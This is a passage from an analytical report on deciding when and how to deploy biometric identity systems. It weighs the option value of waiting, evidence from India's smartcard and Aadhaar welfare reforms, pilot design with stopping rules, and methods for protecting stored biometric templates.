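Launching this version is worth 20 − 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 84, which is 34 more than launching the original design and 4 more than waiting. If the probability of the bad outcome is *p*, launching this version is worth 110 − 130*p*.

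| Chance of the bad outcome | Launch original design | Launch correctable design | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **113** | 107.4 | 98 |
| 5% | 102.5 | **103.5** | 95 |
| 8% | 92 | **99.6** | 92 |
| 20% | 50 | **84** | 80 |
| 40% | −20 | 58 | **60** |

The correctable design is best when the chance of the bad outcome is between about 4.5 and 33 per cent. Below that range, the ministry is too unlikely to need the protection to justify paying 10 for it. Above it, even a loss of 30 is likely enough that the ministry does better to find out first.

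The design is better than waiting because the ministry collects most of the first-period benefits and still limits the damage. But at 20 per cent its lead is only 4, and that depends on two estimates that a vendor has every reason to understate. Waiting would be better if the extra cost were above 14 instead of 10. It would also be better if the loss left after correction were above 50 instead of 30, since the design would then be worth less than 90 − 0.2 × 50 = 80.

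The second estimate, 30, needs closer scrutiny because it has to include all the harm that remains after correction, for everyone affected. The ministry can issue new templates in an afternoon, but the enrolled people can still bear most of the harm because a thief who copied the original face images has them for good. If the engineers counted only the ministry's costs, the true figure could easily be above 50.

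### Sunstein's precautionary principle

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a general policy based on this reasoning, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the price as a premium that society pays to freeze the status quo while it gathers information.

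The principle does not specify how large a premium to accept, but the model can be used to calculate the limit. In the benefits ID example, the premium is the 20 in first-period benefits that the ministry gives up. With the second-period figures unchanged, the ministry should be willing to give up as much as 50, the QOV. If the system would bring 60 in its first period, for example by feeding people whom the present register misses, the premium would be too high, and the ministry should launch even the original design rather than wait.

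An irreversible action can therefore still be worth taking. Arrow and Fisher held in 1974 that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes this passage in reply to a critic.

Sunstein's caveats are just as important for a deployer. Delay can also do irreversible harm, a problem that American courts faced in the 1970s and 1980s. Some appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and readily halted projects, but they made an exception where the halt would itself do irreparable damage. For instance, blocking a logging road could keep foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told courts to weigh the harms on both sides. Likewise, a ministry that waits a year to replace its paper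 register keeps all of the register's faults for that year.

Sunstein also warns that the losses from keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear them. In the benefits ID case, part of the 20 that the ministry gives up by waiting is money that poor households would have received sooner. The delay does not affect the pay of the officials who decide to wait.

### Counting the option value only once

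In the benefits ID example, the value of waiting, 80, already includes the quasi-option value (QOV), because the analyst assumed that the ministry would launch only if the storage was secure. Adding the QOV again would count it twice and raise the value of waiting to 130.

At 20 per cent, adding the QOV a second time does no damage, since waiting beats the original design anyway. At 5 per cent, it changes the decision. Launching the original design is worth 102.5 and waiting is worth 95, so the ministry should choose launching over waiting. An analyst who added the QOV of 12.5 again would value waiting at 107.5 and recommend a delay that is worth 7.5 less than launching.

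Fisher and Hanemann explain QOV as a correction for a common shortcut, in which analysts replace an uncertain quantity with its average even though a later decision could take account of its true value. Analysts who draw the full decision tree don't need the correction. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for government economists, likewise treats QOV as what a decision-maker gains by using a better procedure, not as a separate kind of value that people place on a forest, like the value of visiting it.

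The OECD found only a handful of estimates of how large the gain is, all about the environment. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified more conservation, but QOV mattered far less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. QOV was large, however, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation that people wanted for committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, came to over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the clean-up on average.

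The Costa Rican result is the more useful warning for a ministry. If the loss in the bad outcome were 90 instead of 250, launching the original design would be worth 82, more than waiting. An error of that size is easy to make because nobody has much experience estimating the loss from a national leak of biometric data. Working on that estimate will probably improve the decision more than refining the option formula.

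### When better information justifies less caution

In the two-period model, the prospect of learning can only favour waiting, because it raises the value of waiting without changing the value of launching. People therefore tend to assume that a prudent government does less while research is under way.

That does not follow when the government chooses how much to do instead of whether to do it. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the answer then depends on how the future value of doing a little more today varies with the probabilities people come to believe. Better information calls for doing less now if that value is a concave function of the probabilities (its graph bends downwards), and more if it is convex. The condition is exact, but in most models it is hard to tell which case applies.

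Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out the answer for one important class of problems. In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much they have consumed in total. Scientists will report on the danger before the second period. This has two opposite effects on consumption today:

- People can leave sacrifices until they know which ones are necessary, so they can afford to consume more now. Gollier and colleagues call this "learn then act".
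- People will also respond more strongly to what they learn, and so expose themselves to more risk later. That is a reason to cut back now, or "act then learn".

The second effect outweighs the first only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Both are properties of the function *v* that converts consumption into well-being. Absolute risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much someone dislikes a gamble. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more someone saves when their future income becomes riskier.

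In a common family of utility functions, relative risk aversion is a constant, γ, and the condition depends only on its value. Absolute risk aversion at consumption *x* is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*, so prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion only when γ is below 1. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the prospect of better information makes no difference to what people should do today. When γ is above 1, that prospect justifies consuming more today. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible.

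The harm from a leak of fingerprint records grows with the number of records held. Suppose a ministry can enrol anywhere from zero to ten million people in the first year and expects a thorough security review at the end of it. The expected review might justify enrolling fewer people in that year, since the ministry may regret every record it has taken, but it might just as well justify enrolling more, since the ministry will know by then whether it needs to stop. The prospect of a review is therefore a weak argument for enrolling fewer people unless someone has worked out how the harm grows and how much of it the ministry could still prevent after the review.

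### When nobody knows the probabilities

No one can say whether the chance of a disastrous leak is 12, 20 or 30 per cent, but often the ministry does not need to know. It can calculate the break-even values, where the best choice changes, and then judge only which side of them the true chance is on. If one expert puts the chance at 10 per cent and another at 30, their disagreement does not affect the choice, because the correctable design is best at both figures and everywhere in between.

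Break-even values are also easier to discuss in public than forecasts. A minister can defend "we think the risk is well above 8 per cent" without claiming to know the exact figure. The OECD points out that even when the probabilities are completely unknown, waiting may help by revealing something about them.

But this answer does not always work. Suppose the experts' estimates run from 2 to 15 per cent, and the ministry can choose only between the original design and waiting. Launching is better by 15 at the low end, waiting is better by 17.5 at the high end, and the break-even value of 8 per cent is near the middle of the range. The ministry then can't decide from the calculation alone and needs to find out whether the true figure is above or below 8 per cent. A correctable design would make the choice easier, because it is never more than 5.6 behind the best option in that range.

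The break-even value also falls as the harm grows. For the original design it is 20 divided by the loss in the bad outcome, so a loss of 2,500 would lower it from 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Deployers cannot tell from experience whether the real chance is above or below such a small figure. If each of the 130 or so countries that use biometrics to catch duplicates had a 0.5 per cent chance of such a disaster, the expected number of disasters would be 0.65, compared with 1.3 if the chance were 1 per cent. A record of one disaster, or none, would be consistent with either chance.

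The model also leaves out any outcome that nobody thought of. If a future government used the register to hunt down a minority, the ministry's careful work on the security of the vendor's storage would not prevent that. A deployer can add such outcomes once someone has imagined them, but the break-even value cannot account for the rest.

### Harms that money cannot represent

Only part of the loss of 250 is money, such as the cost of fraud and of issuing new credentials. The rest is an official's guess at how much it matters to people that others can recognise them for life against their will. Money cannot make up for such a loss, but Sunstein accepts that anyone who has to decide must put at least an implicit price on it.

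The ministry can deal with this by leaving the harm to people out of the calculation and then considering what the result implies. Suppose that 90 of the 250 is money and the other 160 stands for the exposure of 5,000 people in hiding whose faces are in the register, including witnesses and women who have left violent husbands. Counting only the money, launching the original design is worth 20 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 90 = 82, and waiting is worth 80.

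Launching is ahead by 2 million dollars, and the ministry can ask whether that gain justifies a 20 per cent chance of exposing 5,000 people. If it launches, it is in effect valuing their exposure at less than 10 million dollars, or 2,000 dollars each. A parliament or the 5,000 people can debate that value much more easily than a figure of 160 in a spreadsheet. They may conclude that nobody has the right to impose the risk at any price. In that case the ministry should stop calculating and look for a system that does not store the faces of those 5,000 people.

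The same test applies to the harm done by waiting. A child who goes hungry for months because a payment system is late may never make up the lost growth, and a ministry that waits implicitly assigns a value to that loss too.

Even a complete and honestly calculated total doesn't show who gains and who loses. The correctable design is worth 84 million dollars, or 8.40 dollars for each of the 10 million people enrolled. That average could combine small savings for nearly everyone with ruin for a few thousand, so the ministry should read it alongside the grades it gave for the enrolled person.

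## Weighing the cost of delay and the use of a pilot

Some of the people who would gain from an early launch have no accepted ID and can't claim anything until they get one. Some of them will never recover what they lose while waiting, so a deployer has to examine the harm from delay as closely as the harm from launching too soon.

### What people lose while they wait

People without ID have trouble getting government support and medical care, buying SIM cards, taking part in elections and applying for jobs, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025). The problem affects women disproportionately, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026). Lacking one document can also keep people from getting another. *South Asia's unprotected poor*, a review of welfare programmes, describes Indians who lacked the papers to apply for a poverty-line ration card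 and, without the card, could not register for a state health insurance scheme.

Some of the harm caused by delay can't be repaired later. A late payment can sometimes make up for a missed one, but a girl with no proof of age may be unable to show that she is too young to work or marry, and papers that reach her at 20 come too late to protect her. *Addressing the Evidence Gap in the Economic and Social Benefits*, a review of research on civil registration, quotes a charity worker in Sierra Leone on abused children without birth certificates: "no one will know if you are a child or not".

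Being refused medical care can also do lasting harm. *Deployment and uptake of COVID-19 vaccines for refugees and migrants* reports a survey of 1,378 refugees and migrants in which 85 (6.2 per cent) said vaccination staff had turned them away for lack of ID. *Health inequalities among homeless adolescents*, a study of 19 young people in Brazil, describes one who left a health centre without treatment and became sicker on the streets.

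This is a strong case for getting people ID quickly, but not always for a biometric system. More than half of the 800 million people without ID are children whose births were never registered, according to a World Bank text republished by eTrade for all, and a clerk can register a birth without collecting biometrics. Among adults, the most common obstacles are the cost of an ID and the travel needed to get it. An authority can also stop asking for documents, as vaccination programmes did in some countries in the refugee survey. A deployer who cites people without ID as a reason to hurry should be able to show that the planned system will reach them sooner than these cheaper remedies would.

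### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Sometimes a biometric system brings large benefits quickly. The best evidence comes from *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016), a study of a new way of paying wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. The wages came from a national scheme that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Workers used to collect their wages at a post office, and many left their passbooks with the local official who recorded their hours.

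Under the new system, a bank's contractor hired a woman in each village to hand out the cash. Recipients put a smartcard into her device and scanned a finger, and the device compared the scan with the fingerprints stored on the card.

The state government let the researchers draw lots for the order in which 296 subdistricts would switch. They put 112 in the first group and 45 in the last, which switched more than two years later. The other 139 switched in between and served as a buffer. The eight districts involved had a rural population of about 19 million. In 2012 the researchers surveyed 8,114 households and compared what people had received with the payments listed in the government's records.

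| Outcome | Areas still waiting | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent collecting a wage payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
| Delay between work and payment | 34 days | 5.8 to 10 days less |
| Weekly household earnings from the scheme | 146 rupees | 35 rupees more |
| Share of wage money that leaked | 30.7% | 12.7 points less |
| Share of pension money that leaked | about 6% | 2.8 points less |

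Leakage is money the government pays out that the intended recipients never get. The 12.7-point estimate is imprecise. Its *p*-value is 0.11, so a system with no effect would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Correcting for the many households that held several job cards added uncertainty. The evidence is stronger for the simpler finding that households received more money while the government's spending did not measurably change.

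The researchers also checked whether the system had shut people out. The share of households that got work rose by 7.1 percentage points from 42 per cent, and pension enrolment did not change. Households at each point in the distribution, from worst-off to best-off, did at least as well as those at the same point in areas still waiting for the system. It is therefore unlikely that many households lost out, but the study can't rule out a few losers because it did not follow the same households over time.

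The last 45 subdistricts had to wait for the system, so the experiment measured the cost of delay directly. Over the seven weeks surveyed, a household in those areas went without about 245 rupees. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that the system reduced wage leakage by 38.5 million dollars a year, more than nine times what it cost to run. Postponing the system for a year of further study would have left most of that money with corrupt officials.

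### Aadhaar checks in Jharkhand

The same researchers found much worse results in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India. Private dealers there run ration shops that supply subsidised grain. The state began to require a fingerprint check against the national Aadhaar database before a dealer could hand over a ration. The experiment covered 132 subdistricts, and 87 of them introduced the checks first.

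The checks alone did not reduce leakage, which was about 20 per cent in the comparison areas in early 2017. But they caused some people to lose rations and others to spend more time collecting them. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critique published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues call this "pain without gain", and Muralidharan and his co-authors accept that the experimental results are consistent with that. In an earlier survey of 890 households by Drèze's group, those whose shops checked fingerprints online made 1.5 trips a month for their grain, against 1.1 where the checks worked offline, although it is unclear whether chance could explain the gap.

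In 2017 the state also cancelled ration cards that had no link to an Aadhaar number, calling them fake. At different times it gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The researchers' data showed that most such cards belonged to real households. One belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died that September after prolonged hunger.

The other step, called reconciliation, began in July. The state cut each dealer's deliveries by the amount of grain he still held according to the digital records. This included undistributed grain from earlier months, much of which dealers had already disposed of, so many had too little for their customers. In the first month, another 1.6 million people, or 13 per cent of recipients in the areas that had introduced the checks first, received nothing. Recipients bore 49 per cent of the cut in deliveries through smaller rations.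 The state suspended the policy within four months.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, conclude that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost benefits at some point during the reforms. Drèze and colleagues reply that the state mostly recovered grain that dealers had stolen earlier, which it could do only once. Muralidharan's team estimated that reconciliation might have worked if it had ignored the old stocks. The critics consider this estimate speculative.

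The experiment can't settle this part of the dispute. The researchers randomised only the fingerprint checks. Reconciliation began everywhere in the same month, so estimates of its effects rely on comparing outcomes before and after it started. There is good evidence that the checks alone did not help, but much weaker evidence about what a better version of reconciliation would have done.

### Why similar technology had different effects

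The two states had different kinds of fraud. In Andhra Pradesh, officials claimed wages in the names of people who had done no work. A fingerprint requirement makes that harder because the person has to be present. The share of job cards with an official payment but no money received fell by 8.4 percentage points, about a third. In Jharkhand, at most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake, and dealers often gave real customers less than their due. If a customer scans her finger and gets 15 kilos of rice instead of 20, the record in the system still looks correct. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) calls the first kind identity fraud and the second quantity fraud, and advises governments to find out which they have before they require biometrics.

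Andhra Pradesh also kept paying people whose cards or fingerprints did not work. After two years, only about half of payments went to people with smartcards, and the other recipients got cash against a paper list. This left some fraud in place, since officials could still collect money for people who did not exist, but it protected genuine recipients. Jharkhand's fallback was supposed to be a one-time code sent to a mobile phone, but few ration recipients had an available phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record.

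The smartcard project introduced new village agents as well as cards, whereas Jharkhand left the same dealers in charge. Within the areas that switched first, researchers found that payments were faster wherever the new agents had taken over, whether or not the recipient had a card, but leakage fell only among people with cards. This comparison was not random, but it suggests that a government could have paid people sooner without taking any fingerprints.

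Finally, the states used the resulting data differently. Jharkhand cancelled cards and cut deliveries, while Andhra Pradesh did not purge its lists or reduce its spending. In their 2022 review, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend using authentication to improve recipients' experience before trying to save money with it.

Two states and two programmes are too few to show how much each difference contributed. The stakes have grown since then. By July 2025, India was extending Aadhaar checks to about 800 million ration recipients, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication of 800M ration beneficiaries underway*. If the checks wrongly excluded 1 per cent of them, 8 million people would lose their rations.

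### Learning that requires deployment

Neither state could have found all this out by waiting, because the answers depended on how its own officials, dealers and recipients would behave. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, whereas the two-period model assumes independent learning.

Their example of dependent learning is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. Their example of independent learning is research on the medicinal properties of plants in a threatened forest. This research takes money and planning, but biologists can do it without the irreversible step of clearing the forest.

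If deployers can get the information they need only by deploying, the case for some deployment grows stronger. How much stronger depends on two questions that Fisher and Hanemann pose: whether there is any other way to get the information, and how much deployment it takes. They were answering the economist Myrick Freeman, who had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. On that assumption, the smallest possible trial is best. If information instead accumulates gradually as a project grows, an intermediate size may be best.

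Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for the environmental decisions they had in mind. Identity systems involve more dependent learning, because so much of the harm comes from local practice. But a deployer should not treat every uncertainty as a reason for a trial. Different uncertainties need different sources of evidence:

| What can reveal the answer | Questions about an identity system |
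|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | How often does the matcher confuse two people? Do known fakes get past the liveness check? Can hired experts break into the template store? |
| A small trial | How many entitled people go unpaid? Do clerks offer the fallback? Does the network work on payday? How do dishonest officials adapt? |
| Years of use | Do fingerprints taken at 60 still match at 80? How often do thieves succeed? Which other organisations come to depend on the system? |
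| A change of government | Will new ministers use the records against people who trusted the old ones? |

Laboratory tests expose few people to harm, so they should come first, but they can't reproduce everything that happens in the field. Bergen makes this point about nuclear reactors, where simulations never capture all the conditions at a real site and meltdowns are too rare to provide good statistics. Following the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, he treats the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, in which people keep learning about the risks after launch.

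Some problems take years to appear. The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* reports the case of Sukra Oram, an Indian woman who enrolled in Aadhaar successfully but could no longer authenticate after old age changed her hands. She died without recovering her benefits. In a one-year pilot, she would have counted as a success. Deployers can partly make up for a short pilot by studying other countries' experience, as long as those countries' populations and procedures are similar enough.

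### A 5 per cent pilot of the benefits ID

In the earlier version of the example, the ministry could learn by waiting because other countries already used the same vendor's storage. Suppose instead that the danger is in how the ministry's own local offices handle the records. Nobody can observe that until the offices start work, so the ministry would learn nothing by waiting.

The other figures stay the same. A full launch gains 20 million dollars in the first period, then has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing 250 million. It is still worth 50 million, but waiting is now worth only 30 million, because the ministry would learn nothing by waiting.

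Now suppose the ministry enrols 5 per cent of the population, or 500,000 people, in the first period. Assume that benefits and harm scale with enrolment, and that the pilot always reveals the bad outcome if it is coming:

- In the first period the ministry gains 5 per cent of 20, which is 1.
- If the offices handle the records safely, it enrols everyone in the second period and gains 100. At an 80 per cent chance, this is worth 80.
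- If they do not, it stops. The people in the pilot still suffer 5 per cent of the harm, a loss of 12.5. At a 20 per cent chance, this costs 2.5.

The pilot is therefore worth 1 + 80 − 2.5 = 78.5, which is 28.5 more than a full launch.

Few pilots are that reliable. Suppose this one reveals the bad outcome only half the time. In the other half, the ministry sees nothing wrong, enrols everyone and loses 250. The average loss when the offices are unsafe is then (12.5 + 250)/2 = 131.25. Multiplying this by the 20 per cent chance that they are unsafe gives an expected loss of 26.25. The pilot is therefore worth 1 + 80 − 26.25 = 54.75, barely more than a full launch.

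In general, if the pilot reveals the bad outcome with probability *r*, it is worth 31 + 47.5*r*.

| Chance that the pilot reveals the bad outcome | Value of the pilot | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 | Full launch (50) |
| 25% | 42.9 | Full launch (50) |
| 40% | 50 | Pilot and full launch equal |
| 50% | 54.75 | Pilot |
| 75% | 66.6 | Pilot |
| 100% | 78.5 | Pilot |

Below 40 per cent, a full launch is better. The top row also applies to a pilot whose results the minister intends to ignore. Such a pilot is 19 worse than launching at once, because it delays 95 per cent of the first-period benefits without affecting the decision.

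A pilot can also raise a false alarm. If a fully revealing pilot wrongly flagged a safe system as unsafe 10 per cent of the time, the overall probability of a false alarm would be 8 per cent. Each false alarm would lose the ministry the 95 it would have gained by expanding. This risk would reduce the pilot's value by 7.6, to 70.9.

A larger pilot is worth its extra risk only if it reveals more. If a pilot of any size revealed everything, each extra percentage point of enrolment would lower the expected value by 0.3, so the ministry should keep the pilot as small as it can. But if a 20 per cent pilot would reveal the bad outcome 80 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent pilot only half the time, the larger pilot has an expected value of 4 + 80 − 0.2 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 250) = 66, which is 11.25 more than the smaller one.

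The benefits lost through delay can outweigh the value of a pilot. If the system would bring more than 50 in its first period instead of 20, a full launch would beat even a 5 per cent pilot that always revealed the truth. A ministry whose present system leaves many people hungry could be in that position. It should still compare a full launch with the correctable design, which is worth 84 on the earlier figures, more than any pilot in the table. That advantage depends on the engineers' estimate that a loss of 30 would remain after correction. If the remaining loss were above 57.5, the fully revealing pilot would be better.

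Harm may not grow in proportion to enrolment. False matches across the whole register grow roughly with the square of enrolment, so a pilot of 500,000 people would produce about one four-hundredth as many as a register of 10 million. The ministry can test the matcher separately on a full-size database.

### What to settle before a pilot starts

A ministry that has announced a pilot, hired staff and invited the press will want the pilot to succeed, so it should publish the following decisions before it enrols anyone.

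The pilot needs a question that its results could answer either way, such as whether more entitled people will go unpaid than under the paper register. That is more precise than asking whether the system works, especially if the ministry states how large a difference would change its plans. The pilot must also include whatever the ministry intends to do with the data. In Jharkhand, a trial of the fingerprint checks alone could not have predicted the effects of the cancellations or reconciliation.

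The sample should include the people the system is most likely to fail, such as manual labourers, the very old and people in places with poor networks. Since enrolling all 10 million people would take nine months anyway, some districts have to go last, and the ministry can draw lots for the order. The later districts then form a fair comparison group with little extra effort. The ministry should also avoid testing only under unusually good conditions. Andhra Pradesh had worked on its smartcards since 2006 and had solved the main practical problems elsewhere before the experiment began, so the results are for a fairly mature system. A trial in the first year might have led the government to give up.

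The ministry should measure what reaches people as well as what its computers record. Someone who has stopped coming to the payment office does not appear in the log of failed fingerprint scans. Lower spending does not prove that fraud has fallen. When India began paying cooking gas subsidies through Aadhaar-linked accounts, household purchases of subsidised gas fell by 11 to 14 per cent, then recovered after the government withdrew the reform. Muralidharan and colleagues find the evidence of reduced fraud compelling, but note that without matching household records, nobody can rule out that some genuine buyers lost out.

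Comparing the new system with the old one matters because the old one fails people too. In the 2019 *State of Aadhaar* survey, 1.5 per cent of ration recipients reported losing benefits because of Aadhaar problems and 3.2 per cent for other reasons. Counting every missed payment in a pilot as the new system's fault will make that system look worse than it is.

The next step is to set a stopping rule, which specifies the result that will halt the pilot. Suppose the ministry can tolerate 1 per cent of entitled people going unpaid each month because of the system, but not 2 per cent. It could phone or visit 2,000 randomly chosen participants every month and suspend the ID requirement if 30 or more had gone unpaid for that reason. In any given month, this rule would have about a 95 per cent chance of triggering a suspension if the true rate were 2 per cent, and about a 2 per cent chance of triggering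 one needlessly if the true rate were 1 per cent.

Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. Over 12 months, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5 per cent. The ministry could therefore respond to an alarm by paying everyone from the paper list straight away, and end the pilot only if a larger survey confirmed the problem. Some events, such as the theft of templates, should stop enrolment without waiting for a count.

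The ministry should name one person who can stop the pilot, and that person should not depend on its success. In Andhra Pradesh the banks and their contractors earned a 2 per cent commission on payments in villages that had switched, so they had a reason to keep switching villages. An auditor or an ombudsman would be a better choice than a vendor or the project's director. That person must also be able to stop the pilot quickly. Jharkhand's government withdrew reconciliation, but only after the policy had deprived 1.6 million more people of food in its first month.

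Finally, participants need to know what will happen to their data if the ministry does not go ahead. A sensible default is to delete the images and templates, including the vendor's copies, by a fixed date but keep the payment records that people need for appeals. The ministry should also guarantee that participants can return to the old system without missing a payment. Otherwise half a million people could be left with an ID that no office accepts, and the ministry would feel pressure to expand the system just to avoid abandoning them.

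### Rare breaches and political misuse

A short pilot can give good estimates of common problems, but an event that does not happen in one year may still be likely over twenty. Suppose that thieves steal from an insecure template store in one year out of ten and never from a secure one. A ministry that initially sees a 20 per cent chance that its store is insecure, and then goes a year without a theft, should lower that estimate only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18.4 per cent.

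In the pilot calculation, this means that *r* is 10 per cent and the pilot is worth only 35.75. The ministry would have to run it for about five years to have a 40 per cent chance of seeing a theft, and most of the population would meanwhile go without the system. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a store of 500,000 records is a less attractive target than one of 10 million. The ministry would learn more within weeks by paying experts to attack the store, which could hold invented records.

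A pilot can also miss rare harms to individuals. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen participants loses a benefit, the true rate of loss could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 30,000 people in a country of 10 million.

Political misuse is even harder to test for. During a pilot, the ministers who designed the system are usually still in office, officials know that researchers are watching, and the register covers too few people to be much use for finding opponents or a minority. All of this can change after the launch. A later government inherits the complete register and whatever data its predecessor chose to collect, so the time to limit that risk is before enrolment begins.

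## Choosing what biometric data to keep

A thief can steal any biometric data a deployer stores, and a later government can inherit it. The table lists the deployer's four main choices, each of which lets the deployer do more than the one above it.

| What the deployer keeps | What it enables | What a breach exposes | What the deployer can replace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biometric | Checks of papers, cards and codes | Personal details and codes | Cards, codes and numbers |
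| A template on the person's own device | One-to-one matching | One template for each device a thief breaks into | The device and its keys |
| Protected templates in a central store | One-to-one matching and deduplication | Little, unless the thief also gets the keys | The stored templates |
| Images in a central store | All of the above, human review, and new templates for new software | Faces, irises and fingerprints that any matcher can use | Only the credentials linked to the images |

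### Doing without a central store

A ministry that collects no biometrics can still look for duplicates by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. Suppose 1 per cent of the 10 million people in the benefits ID example register twice, and each extra registration costs 100 dollars a year. Perfect deduplication would save 10 million dollars a year. If comparing personal details catches half the duplicates, adding fingerprints can save at most another 5 million dollars a year, and the ministry has to weigh that saving against the harm of a leak.

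To stop people from using someone else's card, a deployer can keep each template on its owner's phone or card chip. The device compares the template with a fresh scan and sends the relying party a signed yes or no. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, considers that well-designed local matching can often be more proportionate and less intrusive than searching a database for a person. A thief also has to attack one device at a time. But local matching doesn't stop someone from registering twice and carrying two cards with the same fingerprint on them.

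Local storage also gives people less control than it seems to if they need a company's app to reach the template. The operator of World ID, an iris-scanning scheme, told users that their data was on "your device", but the AEPD observed that they could reach it only through the operator's app. The company can also stop supporting the app. Yoti, a digital identity company, withdrew its app from Spain in September 2026 after a fine of 950,000 euros over biometric data, according to *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026). Existing users keep the app but get no more updates, and only they can delete their accounts.

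### What a protected template has to do

Deduplication needs a store that the system can search. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets three requirements for templates in such a store:

- **Irreversibility** means that nobody can reconstruct the original face, finger or iris from the stored template.
- **Unlinkability** means that nobody can tell whether two templates in different systems, such as a bank's and a clinic's, come from the same person.
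- **Renewability** means that the deployer can cancel a template and make a new, independent one from the same finger.

Irreversibility is desirable here, although the word usually describes a danger. A theft is hardest to undo when the stolen templates lack it.

Ordinary face templates can be turned back into recognisable pictures of a face. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, trained a neural network to do this. They set the matcher to let in one impostor in 1,000. It accepted 95.2 per cent of the rebuilt faces when it compared them with the photo behind the stolen template, and 58 per cent when it compared them with a different photo of the same person. The higher figure is roughly the risk to the system that lost the template, and the lower one is roughly the risk to other systems the person uses. Shahreza and Marcel (2023),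 in *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems Using 3D Face Reconstruction*, also tested the attack physically by holding printed and on-screen rebuilt faces up to a camera.

Encrypting the disk does not solve this, because a database in use has to hold readable codes in memory while it compares them, and an intruder who gets into the running system can copy them. The Bavarian Data Protection Authority explained this in its 2024 decision on World ID and concluded that the protection has to be built into the data itself. Engineers have four main ways to do that.

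### Four ways to protect a template

**Cancelable transforms** scramble the template before storage. Suppose software turns a face into a list of 512 numbers, *v*. The deployer multiplies *v* by a secret matrix *R* and stores the result, *Rv*. If *R* is a rotation, the distance between any two faces stays the same, so matching works as well as before. After a theft, the deployer chooses a new *R*. But a thief who also stole the old *R* can reverse the rotation and recover *v*.

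A transform that discards information prevents this, for example by storing only whether each of 200 random combinations of the numbers is positive or negative. It reduces accuracy somewhat and makes renewal harder, because the deployer can't compute a new version from the old one and needs either the original images or fresh scans. For the benefits ID, fresh scans would take nine months, as the first enrolment did.

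**Error-tolerant key schemes** hide a secret key behind the biometric. Juels and Wattenberg described the best-known version in *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (1999). In a toy example, the template is 10110. The system picks a secret digit, 1, repeats it five times (11111) and stores 01001, which marks where the template and the repeated secret differ. Later the same finger gives a slightly different reading, 10010. Flipping the digits marked by the stored string gives 11011. Most of these digits are 1s, so the system recovers the secret despite the error. It checks the result against a one-way hash of the secret and never has to store the template.

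The toy version leaks badly, because a thief who knows that the repeated secret is either 00000 or 11111 also knows that the template is either 01001 or 10110. Real schemes use better codes and longer templates. In a test on 70 eyes, Hao, Anderson and Daugman (2006), in *Combining Crypto with Biometrics Effectively*, recovered keys of up to 140 bits from irises 99.5 per cent of the time.

**Encrypted matching** uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server computes how similar two faces are, and the holders of the key decrypt only the answer. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested the encryption with lists of 512 numbers and found it resource-intensive but workable. Preparing one enrolment took about 2.3 seconds and produced a file of about 192 megabytes before compression. In three runs of 16,384 enrolments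 each, every result checked was correct. Anyone who holds the whole key can still decrypt everyone's template, so designs of this kind divide the key among a committee.

**Splitting** divides each template among several computers. Suppose one number in the template is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The system gives one computer a random number, 62, and the other 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which leaves 07. Someone who sees only one of these numbers learns nothing about the 7. To multiply the hidden 7 by a 3 from a new scan, one computer calculates 3 × 62 = 186, which leaves 86, and the other calculates 3 × 45 = 135, which leaves 35. The results add up to 121, which leaves 21, or 3 × 7. Repeating this for every number in the template gives a similarity score without reassembling the template. The computers can also renew their pieces by adding a random number to one and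 subtracting it from the other, so a thief can't combine a piece stolen last month with one stolen today to recover the template.

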